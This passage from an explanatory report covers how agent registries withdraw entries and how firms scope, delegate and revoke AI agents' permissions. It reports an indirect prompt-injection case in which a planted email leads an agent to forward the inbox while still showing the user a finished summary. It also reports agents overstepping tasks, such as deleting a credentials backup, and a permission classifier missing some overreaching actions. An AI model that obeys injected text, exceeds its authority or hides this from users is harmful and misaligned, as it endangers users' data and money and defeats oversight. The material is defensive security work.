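Even so, they can help a registry decide how to use its reviewers. If 50 of the day's 5,000 items are bad, 200 random checks would find about two of them. The language-model scanner would flag about 31 bad items and 927 good ones. Reviewers could check only a fifth of those flags, and would find about six bad items. The static scanner would flag only 11 bad items, but also only 229 good ones. Reviewers could check most of those flags, and would find about nine bad items. The scanner that misses more can therefore be more useful to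 an overworked team, because it wastes less of their time. The penalty needed for deterrence would also fall, from 25 times the gain with random checks to between five and six times with the static scanner.

This advantage would shrink once attackers learned what the scanner looks for. If reviewers read only flagged items, a publisher who avoids a flag also avoids review. In Xiong and Zhang's study, the specialists judged that 24 percent of the skills no scanner flagged still needed attention. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping, even though they find fewer bad items per hour of work.

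There is only poor evidence that popularity and other simple features can help a registry decide what to check first. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, were associated with a listing still being visible at a later date. None of the associations held across different groups of listings, and the one for downloads reversed between March and June. The test is indirect, since a listing may disappear for innocent reasons, but it gives a registry little reason to trust a skill based on its download count.

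### Withdrawing an entry

Registries also need a way to withdraw entries they have accepted. *Agent Registry (AREG)* (van Bussel, 2026), an individual draft with no standing as a standard, proposes a registry that differs from the two working ones mainly in who can withdraw an entry.

| | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub | AREG (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who withdraws an entry | The maintainers | Staff or automatic rules | The entry's publisher |
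| What outsiders still see | The entry's details, marked "deleted" | Little or nothing while a listing is hidden | The entry, with the reason for withdrawal |
| How a publisher can object | A public request on GitHub | A new scan or an appeal | No procedure |

AREG works well when an honest publisher discovers a fault. The publisher withdraws the faulty version and gives a reason, and software that requests that version receives a refusal that includes the reason. Withdrawal is permanent, so a publisher who withdraws a version by mistake has to release it again under a new number. The AREG draft is much weaker against a malicious publisher, who has no wish to withdraw anything. It recommends that registries review entries and accept reports of abuse, but gives them no procedure for withdrawing someone else's entry.

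In the MCP Registry, by contrast, publishers cannot delete their own entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This preserves evidence of cheating but also prevents honest developers from retiring a server. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy or have security holes, so a server can stay listed even when the maintainers know it is unsafe. They advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

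Both designs keep a record of what they withdraw, which matters because people may still have copies. Someone who installed a skill last month needs to be able to find out that the registry has since withdrawn it, and why. If the listing disappears, they can't tell whether the skill was malware or its author lost interest. Researchers also need the record. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files and the text of its user comments both became unavailable, and the researchers could continue only because they had saved their own copies.

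A registry can delete a harmful file but keep a record of its name, version, digital fingerprint and the reason for removal. The MCP Registry's maintainers reserve the power to erase these details too when the name or description is itself unlawful.

### The cost of removing the wrong thing

Fast removal limits the spread of malware, but it also lets people attack honest publishers. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub began in February to hide any skill that more than three users had reported, and each user could have up to 20 reports open at once. Four accounts together could therefore have hidden 20 of a competitor's skills until a moderator stepped in. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, people who abuse reporting may face action against their own accounts, and moderators can lift a hold after a false alarm.

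ClawHub has since automated more of the process. It scans daily for signs that publishers are abusing the site and automatically sends a warning with a deadline to any who cross a threshold. If a publisher is still over the threshold at the next scan after the deadline, ClawHub may automatically act against the account. Weaker signals don't trigger this. An earlier version of ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* page had no such step.

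Automatic removal is risky because scanners raise many false alarms. In *MalSkills* (2026), a detection tool flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and two researchers who examined each one confirmed 400 as malicious. Removing every flagged skill might have taken down more than 200 legitimate ones, although some of the unconfirmed skills may have been malicious in ways the researchers missed. Doing too little is also risky, since the same study found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

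A registry should weigh the harm of leaving a malicious item up against the harm of removing an innocent one. If *p* is the probability that a flagged item is harmful, *H* the harm that removal would prevent and *C* the harm done by removing an innocent item, removal is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. At the rate in *MalSkills*, *p* is about 0.65, so removal is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 0.55 times *C*. Password-stealing software easily meets that test. A clumsy advertisement may not, especially if removing the package that contains it would break other people's programs.

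A mistaken temporary hold does less harm than a mistaken permanent ban, so a registry can justify a hold on weaker evidence. If the feed's operator wrongly suspends the firm's agent for a day, the firm loses a day of notices, but if the ban is permanent, it may lose the whole business. A sensible registry would therefore hide a dangerous item at once, tell the publisher why, and have a person decide within a fixed time whether to restore it.

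According to the OpenClaw documentation, ClawHub publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, correct the fault and upload a new one. They can also request another scan or, for some listings, appeal. Another scan may repeat the first one's error, so a publisher who has done nothing wrong needs the option to appeal. The MCP Registry takes appeals as public requests on GitHub, where anyone can follow the discussion. Its policy sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't require someone other than the original decision-maker to give it.

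### Whether one operator should decide

The main argument for letting one operator remove published material is speed. In the campaign Li and colleagues describe, each platform could take down the malicious skills within hours because it needed nobody else's consent. A vote among registries or a hearing before an independent panel would have left the skills up for longer.

Private directories often claim wide discretion over what they list. Anthropic states in the terms of its MCP directory that it has no obligation to include a server and may remove one. Most developers can tolerate this. They lose customers if their server is removed, but it still works and they can offer it elsewhere.

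The stakes are higher when websites consult a registry before letting an agent in. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* compares the commercial registries that score agents to credit bureaus. Its author asks what an agent's owner can do when a registry lowers the agent's score, and in which country's courts. He wants registries to publish how they judge agents and to record every downgrade in a log that anyone can inspect. He also argues that whoever supplies the evidence about an agent should not also judge it. He is promoting his own firm, which keeps such logs, but his objection is still valid because an owner can't contest a score without knowing what it was based on.

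A log may not be enough if the registry's operator keeps it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that signatures show a log's entries are authentic but don't stop the operator from censoring or selectively deleting them. It proposes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the records on a blockchain, so that no single party controls the evidence. Nobody has yet tested this design in use. It could help a publisher prove that an operator had tampered with the record, but it wouldn't oblige the operator to restore a listing.

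Competition between registries also limits an operator's power. Directories that copy the MCP Registry's entries may set their own moderation policies, and under AREG anyone may run a registry and users may consult several. A publisher whom one operator treats unfairly can go to another, but publishers of malware will also look for the registry with the weakest checks. If operators share their removal notices and the reasons for them, each can decide for itself whether a publisher deserves a second chance.

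Competition protects a publisher less when many sites rely on the same registry. A firm could manage if one of ten price feeds dropped its agent on the operator's decision alone. If all ten consult one registry, a mistaken entry blocks the agent from all of them, and the firm needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the registry who can order a correction.

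## Scoping permissions to actions and resources

Once a feed admits the firm's agent or a seller accepts its credential, the agent's identity is established, but the firm still has to decide what the agent may do. For software to apply that decision without asking anyone, the permission needs seven fields: the principal, the agent, the action, the resource, the conditions, the recipient and the expiry. The data-buying agent's permission could look like this.

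| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The firm |
| Agent | Whichever agent can sign with the firm's purchasing key |
| Action | Buy |
| Resource | Market data on metals |
| Conditions | At most 20 dollars per purchase and 2,000 dollars a day |
| Recipient | The wallets of 40 sellers the firm has approved |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. on Friday |

The software refuses a request unless it satisfies every field of the permission. Suppose the agent makes these four requests on a Tuesday.

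| Request | Result | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved seller 12 dollars for a copper price, with 300 dollars already spent that day | Allowed | None; all seven match |
| Pay an approved seller 10 cents for a tin price, with 1,999.90 dollars already spent | Allowed | Conditions (the total is exactly 2,000 dollars) |
| Pay 12 dollars for a copper price to a wallet that isn't on the list | Refused | Recipient |
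| Pay an approved seller 5 dollars for a list of its customers | Refused | Resource |

With only a budget limit, all four requests would have gone through. The third could be an attempted theft, since anyone who can alter a seller's page can tell the agent that the payment address has changed. The fourth costs little but could put the firm in breach of privacy law.

The agent needs a separate permission for its price notices, with "post" as the action, the public feed as the recipient and 100 notices an hour as the condition. If the firm cancels that permission, the agent can still buy data.

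The recipient field is the hardest to fill in. A fixed list of 40 sellers keeps out thieves, but also any new seller with a better price. The firm could instead write a rule, such as "any seller whose registry entry names a verified company". The agent could then deal with unfamiliar sellers, but the permission would be only as strict as the registry's checks.

### Access lists and capabilities

A resource's operator can keep an access list of who may use it. The operator of the price feed might list the agents that may post, then check the list whenever an agent submits a notice. Websites work this way when they use Web Bot Auth to decide which agents' keys to accept.

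Under a capability system, the agent presents a token that is itself the permission. The feed checks that the token is genuine and covers the request, without checking who it was issued to.

An access list shows the operator every agent that has access, and the operator can remove an agent by deleting a line. But the operator has to know each agent in advance, which is difficult when most of them belong to strangers. Tokens work better for strangers' agents, and the issuer can make a token very narrow, such as one that allows a single purchase in the next five minutes. But a thief can use a stolen token unless the issuer ties it to the agent's key. Agents can also pass tokens to their helpers, which makes the tokens harder to cancel.

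*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a capability system for coding agents. Before the agent reads any of the project's files, the program that runs it uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a limit on authority for the whole task. Helper agents can receive only authority within that limit. Because the limit is already set when the agent reads the files, an attacker cannot raise it by hiding an instruction in one of them.

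### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to its owner's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one of them named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it, although the user had no permission to change that file. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces it to systems that treat naming a thing as permission to act on it.

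AI agents are especially prone to this because they take instructions in ordinary language, and anything they read may contain some. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An unprotected agent may forward the inbox and still post the summary, so the user sees a finished task and suspects nothing. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

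Capabilities would have protected Hardy's billing file, because the user would have had to hand the compiler a token for the output file and had no token for the billing file. They protect an AI agent less well, because the agent holds tokens for everything it may do and chooses among them after reading the attacker's text. It is safer not to give the agent the dangerous permission during that task.

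Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules, works on this principle. In the email example, it first lets the agent search only for the email with the task list. After the agent reads the list, a language model proposes rules that would let the agent read recent emails and post to Slack. The rules take effect once someone approves them. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the posting rule to that name. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox.

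*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each use is authorised. In such a framework, an agent with a payment tool can pay anyone unless the developer adds a check.

### What a broad OAuth scope leaves out

Most online services grant permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, which are permissions defined by the service, such as "read mail" or "read and write mail". This works tolerably for a calendar program whose developer decided in advance what it would do. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so a "read and write mail" scope for the whole mailbox lets it read or change any message it chooses.

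The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's software records this correctly, but when it requests a token, the only matching scope is permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the token, finds it valid and delivers the message. Each component followed its rules, but the token did not include the user's limits on recipient and content.

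Companies also request wider scopes than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested permission for more operations than their advertised functions required.

| Connector | Operations permitted | Operations under the narrowest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
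| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only read access but requested permission to change and delete emails. The extra permission for Claude's file storage was optional. These findings date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since.

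Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, let a program request more specific permissions by sending a structured list instead of a label. Each item has a type and can name the actions, the service's address and the particular resource, along with any fields the type adds. A payment type, for instance, can include an amount, a currency and a payee. The firm's agent could ask to pay 12 dollars to one seller and receive a token good for that payment only.

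RFC 9396 standardises the form of such a request but leaves each service to define its own types. An agent that often deals with new sellers may therefore find that each one describes a purchase differently. The service also has to enforce the details. If the mail service in Zhou and Zhang's example accepted a request that named Alice but didn't check that the message was addressed to her, it would still send the summary to Bob.

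### Envelopes and payment mandates

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a more complete permission, the Agent Authorization Envelope, which borrows from RFC 9396. His company, MolTrust, runs the system. An envelope is a signed file with three blocks:

- **Mandate** sets out the purpose, the actions the agent may and may not take, and whether it may delegate. In Kroehl's example, a shopping agent may use the part of a shop's site that handles orders but not the part for administrators, and may not delegate.
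- **Constraints** sets limits. The shopping agent may spend up to 250,000 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) per transaction and act 20 times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. It may deal only with parties whose trust score is at least 60.
- **Validity** names the issuer and the agent, gives the start and end dates (here three months apart), and provides an address where others can check whether the issuer has revoked the envelope.

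Software that reads an envelope refuses anything the envelope doesn't expressly allow. If one line allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence. Authority can only shrink when an agent passes it on, and every envelope has to expire. If the revocation address doesn't respond, MolTrust's system refuses the request.

Kroehl's example doesn't state the unit of its order limit, and it sets no daily total. If the limit is in whole USDC, the agent could place 240 orders in a twelve-hour day, worth up to 250,000 dollars each and 60 million dollars in total. But payment software often counts USDC in millionths of a token, which would make the limit 25 cents an order, or 60 dollars a day. Two programs that read the limit differently would disagree by a factor of a million.

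MolTrust issues a signed verdict that anyone can recheck, and the relying party decides whether to act on it, so a refusal doesn't block a transaction by itself. A firm that wants a refusal to stop its own agent has to put the check in its payment software.

A payment mandate is a signed statement of what a buyer has authorised an agent to pay for. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, a buyer who is present to approve a purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items, the price and the seller. A buyer who won't be present signs an intent mandate in advance, which describes what the agent may buy, the maximum price and when the authorisation expires. Another mandate shows the payment network and the bank that an agent took part. The firm could hardly sign a cart mandate for each ten-cent purchase, so it would have to rely on intent mandates.

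Mandates are most useful in a dispute. If the firm denies ordering a copper price, the seller can produce the signed mandate, and an arbitrator can compare it with the sale. The mandate can't show whether the price was accurate.

Card networks can do something similar with tokens. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents tokens that stand in for a customer's card number. The network can cancel an agent's token without replacing the customer's card. With tokens, the buyer depends on the network and the bank to apply any limits, whereas anyone with the right public key can check a signed mandate.

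### What narrow permissions prevent and cost

Researchers have no agreed way to score these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that scores should count wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. If only blocked attacks counted, a system that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads while working. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

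Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, compared his own permission system with Progent on AgentDojo, using the same model for both and hand-written rules for Progent. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents completed about 59 percent of the banking tasks and 87 percent of the office tasks with his system, and about 60 and 89 percent with Progent. The banking figures don't show how many failures the permissions caused, because the agent might have failed many of those tasks without them.

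*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured that drawback directly, though for general security restrictions rather than permissions written for each task. The researchers, at the company Accomplish AI, gave twelve coding agents the same 89 tasks under three sets of restrictions, with three attempts at each task. The agents had full administrator rights in the loosest setting but not in the middle one. The strictest setting also limited which internet addresses they could reach and made most of the file system read-only.

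All twelve agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest rules, but the size of each effect varied. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points and its cost rose by 21 percent. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167 percent, from about $46 to $123 for the full set of tasks. The ranking of individual agents is uncertain because there were so few attempts per task.

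Some of that loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required an action that the strictest rules forbid. Those seven can account for at most 7.9 points, so Claude Sonnet 5 must also have failed tasks it could have completed within the rules. Blocked agents typically kept trying until time ran out or submitted a wrong answer. The automatic grader also rejected some valid solutions, so the measured losses are slightly too large.

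Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate, which fell from 71.9 to 56.6 percent at that step and then to 53.9 percent when the other restrictions were added. A firm that adds restrictions one at a time can find out which one lowers an agent's success rate most.

The agents in this experiment learned of the restrictions only through error messages. A firm can tell its agent the limits in advance, which might prevent some of the wasted effort. Progent returns an explanation with each refusal so that the agent can try another way.

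### Deciding how much a task needs

Limiting a permission to what a task requires means knowing what the task requires, which MiniScope tries to work out automatically. It first uses each service's documentation to determine which operations each scope permits. The agent then submits a plan, and an optimisation solver finds the set of scopes that covers the plan while permitting the fewest operations. MiniScope asks the user for any of these scopes the agent doesn't already have.

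A language model could choose the scopes instead of the solver. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 percent. For requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12 percent more operations than necessary on average, while those of Qwen3, an open model, permitted more than twice as many. The solver was also much faster, adding 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took.

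These experiments measured how narrow the permissions were, not whether MiniScope stops attacks or lets agents finish their work. In an experiment summarised in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models both omitted permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Making a model more cautious or more permissive would fix one error but worsen the other.

Sometimes a task has no single narrowest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In one case, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two scopes. One permits 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to the data. The other is read-only but permits 565 operations across 27 services. A firm should choose the read-only scope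 if it fears damage, but may prefer the other if it fears leaks. MiniScope's solver counts operations, so it would favour the scope that lets the agent change data.

Xu found this problem in about 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, but in only 3.2 percent of tasks built around Google's resources. He generated the tasks from the tables, so agents in real use may encounter the problem more or less often. Microsoft's privilege ratings don't resolve it. One task can be done with either a permission that reaches 355 parts of the service or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft gives both its highest rating.

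Newer models are better at choosing permissions from a list. When Xu had six of them choose from a mix of minimal and broader permissions, they picked a minimal one 99 percent of the time. But in 22 percent of cases, another option was at least as good on every measure of risk he used. He recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

The permissions an agent needs depend on how it plans to do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. The agent can process approved records on the user's own machine, or it can retrieve a larger set of records and send them to an outside analysis service. A solver can find the fewest permissions the second plan needs, but that plan still discloses records to the outside service, which the first plan avoids. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest that agents look for a plan that fits the permissions they already have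 before asking for more.

An agent often has to look things up before it can plan, as in Progent's example of the emailed task list. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising such tasks in stages. The user first permits a limited search, and the agent then asks for any further permissions the search shows it needs. Under this scheme, the firm might let its agent read sellers' catalogues freely but require separate permission before it pays. Reading a catalogue still exposes the agent to text the seller wrote, so requests for more permission have to go to someone the seller can't influence.

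When an agent repeats a task, a firm can test which permissions it needs. Aletheia, a tool for coding agents from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), removes one permission at a time and runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the agent didn't need that permission for that task. The agent might still need the permission for another task, so the method's usefulness depends on which tasks the firm tests. The firm also needs a safe copy of the environment so that repeated runs don't make real payments.

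### Asking the user

Most of these systems ask a person when the agent needs a new permission. MiniScope offers choices familiar from phones: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or don't allow. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, without human participants, and found that users would have to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" faced only a few questions at the start, but gave the agent lasting access to everything it had needed.

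Progent requires a person's approval only for changes that widen a permission. A solver compares the old and new rules, and the change takes effect automatically if every call the new rules allow was already allowed. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval. The approval step protects against a language model that an attacker has tricked into proposing a dangerous rule, provided the reviewer notices the danger.

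People often don't notice, or don't mind, when an agent oversteps its authority. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional background in software. Some approved each of an agent's actions, some left the review to a model, and the rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for different kinds of consequence.

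The rule-writers mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the user had requested, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. They approved such actions at a higher rate than either of the other groups. Some users may have been happy with the extra work, so not all of the approvals were necessarily mistakes. But the results give firms little reason to expect that approval prompts will stop an agent from overreaching.

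Asking people for approval also doesn't scale. If the firm's agent makes 20,000 purchases a day and asks about one in a hundred, someone has to make 200 decisions a day. Handing those decisions to a model reduces the work but introduces errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's permission classifier, which reduces how often people have to approve an agent's actions, missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 selected actions in which an agent had overstepped.

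*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes listing the expected calls in a plan before the agent reads any outside material. Ordinary code compares each call with the plan, and only calls that don't fit go to a second model for a closer check, which is slower and less predictable. Routine purchases would then pass quickly.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

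Limits on an agent's actions are more reliable when a separate program enforces them than when they appear only in the agent's instructions. A model reads its instructions in the same stream as the web pages and emails it works on, so an attacker's text in those sources may override them. A program that checks each payment against a numerical limit applies the same check regardless of that text.

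Agents also exceed what a task requires when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was a backup of login credentials. Three agents deleted the backup. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between a more powerful tool and a weaker but sufficient one. Six of the eleven agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30 percent of cases.

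*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that authorisation errors are still widespread among coding agents in real use, even those built on the most advanced models.

The strongest way to limit an agent is to withhold credentials from it. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons. MiniScope applies this idea by storing the user's real credentials in a separate program. The agent gets only a temporary session token, which it attaches to each request. The separate program checks the request against the user's permissions and adds the real credential only if the request passes. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore can't steal the real credential and use it elsewhere.

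The check also has to cover every route to the resource. If the firm checks purchases made through its payment tool but also lets the agent run programs on a machine that stores the wallet's key, the agent can write a program that pays directly and bypasses the check. Davidovich and colleagues prevented this kind of bypass in their experiment by setting the restrictions in the operating system, so that the same limits applied to any program an agent started.

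A tool, like a registered agent, can change while keeping the same name. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to another company. The firm therefore has to review the permission whenever the tool changes.

A permission also can't stop an attacker who stays inside it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't prevent an attacker from getting the agent to use an existing scope in a different way. For example, an agent with permission to send mail can send it to the wrong person. The firm's permission is narrower because it names the recipients, but a dishonest seller among the 40 could still persuade the agent to buy 100 worthless prices at 20 dollars each. Every payment would satisfy all seven fields, and the firm would lose the full 2,000 dollars it had authorised for the day.

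## Passing authority between agents and taking it back

If the firm's permission allows delegation, its data-buying agent can hire a helper agent and give it some of that authority. The helper may pass some of it to another agent. Each grant adds a link to a delegation chain that begins with a person at the firm. The relying party gets a request from an agent that nobody at the firm has heard of, and has to work out whether the firm's authority extends to that agent.

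OAuth handles chains of delegation poorly. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and passes authority only once, to one program. Agents often act long after the person has left, and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the person's token, which makes the two indistinguishable, or to give the agent a broad permanent key.

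### What to check at each link

A relying party should be able to confirm five things about every grant in the chain:

- The party that made the grant signed it.
- That party held the authority itself and was free to delegate it.
- The new permission is no wider than the old one in any field, from the action to the expiry.
- The agent using the grant holds the key that the grant names.
- The grant has not expired, and nobody has revoked it or a grant it depends on.

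A service has to check every link in the delegation chain, not just the last. If the data-buying agent, which may spend 20 dollars per purchase, signs a permission for a helper to spend 50, the signature is valid. The service can detect the excess only by comparing the two grants. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, therefore requires services to validate the whole chain. It also requires explicit consent to each delegation, recommends time limits, and lets services cap the chain's length.

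### Linking a person to an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to build the first link from existing login systems. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a statement of what it may do. A service that deals with the agent can then check three tokens:

| Token | Who signs or issues it | What it contains |
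|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The identity provider | Who the user is, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | The identity provider, in the simplest arrangement | Which agent this is, and optionally its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user | What the agent may do, when the permission ends, and references to the other two tokens |

The references can be hashes, short codes computed from each token's contents. They stop anyone from attaching the user's permission to a different agent.

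An agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's full access. The agent can only read text, so it recommends a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

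South and colleagues also suggest that users describe limits in plain language and that a language model translate those limits into formal rules for the user to approve. For example, a user might let an agent edit a project's folders but not its financial ones. They want ordinary software to enforce the approved rules, because a model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data". The user still has to notice any mistake in the translation.

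### Narrowing a token without asking anyone

The delegation token passes authority from a person to an agent. If the agent hires a helper, it needs a way to pass on only part of that authority. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can narrow without anyone else's help. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

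Suppose that at 10:30 the data-buying agent wants to let a helper spend up to 200 dollars with one seller over the next ten minutes. The firm's payment software has already issued the agent a macaroon, and the agent adds those three restrictions to it.

| Who adds the text | Text | Key for the hash | Resulting signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software | Identifier 8841 | The software's secret key | S0 |
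| Payment software | At most 2,000 dollars a day | S0 | S1 |
| Agent | At most 200 dollars in total | S1 | S2 |
| Agent | Only seller 17 | S2 | S3 |
| Agent | Until 10:40 | S3 | S4 |

The helper receives all the text but only the last signature, S4. It can add a restriction by using S4 as the next key. To remove the time limit, it would need S3, which it never received and can't compute from S4. If it changes 200 to 500, the signatures no longer match.

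When the helper asks to pay 12 dollars to seller 17 at 10:35, the payment software recomputes the series from its secret key. It then checks that the result equals S4 and that the purchase satisfies every restriction. A helper that adds "at most 500 dollars" gains nothing, because the 200-dollar limit still applies.

This takes very little computing time. On the researchers' test machine, a keyed hash took about 3 microseconds, while generating a new public/private key pair took 54,000. But verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, which could also be used to forge one, so only the service that issued it can verify it. Seller 17 can't check the helper's macaroon and has to rely on the payment software. To guard against theft, a macaroon can include a restriction requiring proof of the holder's identity.

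### Asking the issuer each time

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines OAuth's own method of passing on authority. The party that needs the new token sends the issuer a token representing the firm, another representing the helper, and the service and scope the helper needs. The issuer applies its own policy and either returns a new token or refuses.

The new token can identify the firm, the helper, and the agents that previously held the authority. The standard lets a service use only the current agent's identity in its decision and treats the earlier agents as history, so the service has to trust that the issuer checked the chain. OIDC-A would have the service validate the chain itself.

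| | Macaroon | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the permission | The agent | The issuer, if its policy requires it |
| Whether delegation works while the issuer is offline | Yes | No |
| Record of who passed the authority on | None, unless a restriction includes it | The issuer can list every agent |
| Effect of cancelling the agent's token | The helper's token fails too, if the issuer deletes the secret key behind both | Usually none on the helper's token |

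Token exchange has a serious weakness. Jones and colleagues specify that an exchange does not closely tie the new token to the old one. An issuer may cancel both together, but the standard doesn't require it. A firm that cancels its agent's token could therefore leave the tokens of its helper agents working.

Two individual drafts are meant to make the delegation history more dependable. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that OAuth has no consistent way to represent agents acting for others across its several token types. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six formats for preserving and checking a chain of actors, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

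### Twenty helpers and 4,000 dollars

Now suppose the agent hires twenty helpers and gives each a 200-dollar token. Each token is narrower than the agent's own, but together they carry 4,000 dollars of authority, twice the agent's 2,000-dollar limit. If each helper hires twenty more on the same terms, the next level has 400 tokens carrying 80,000 dollars. Every token passes the five checks because they compare each grant only with the one above it.

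Each macaroon still includes the firm's limit of 2,000 dollars a day, but the limit holds only if someone adds up all the helpers' purchases. If the payment software keeps a separate total for each token, or the helpers pay through services that don't share their figures, the helpers can spend the full 4,000 dollars.

The agent could instead divide its budget, giving twenty helpers 100 dollars each. Any money a helper doesn't need then goes unused until that helper's token expires. The firm also can't count on the agent to divide the budget correctly, especially if an attacker has influenced the agent.

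Under token exchange, the issuer sees every request and could refuse the eleventh helper if it counted them, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to keep count. Zhou and Zhang point to Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* as a system that tracks budgets across a session. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides on actions one at a time. Otherwise, two helpers could each spend the last 20 dollars at the same moment.

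### Three ways to revoke a permission

The firm may need to take authority back before a task ends, perhaps because a helper has started buying worthless data. It can let tokens expire quickly, publish a list of cancelled ones, or have relying parties check whether each token is still valid when they receive it.

| Method | Delay before the permission stops | Dependence on the issuer | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
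| Short expiry | Up to the token's remaining life | The issuer must be online for each renewal | The issuer learns when the agent is active |
| Revocation list | Until the relying party next downloads the list | The relying party can use its last copy during an outage | Anyone who can read the list sees what the issuer has cancelled |
| Online check | Almost none | The issuer must answer for every request | The issuer can learn which sellers the agent uses, and when |

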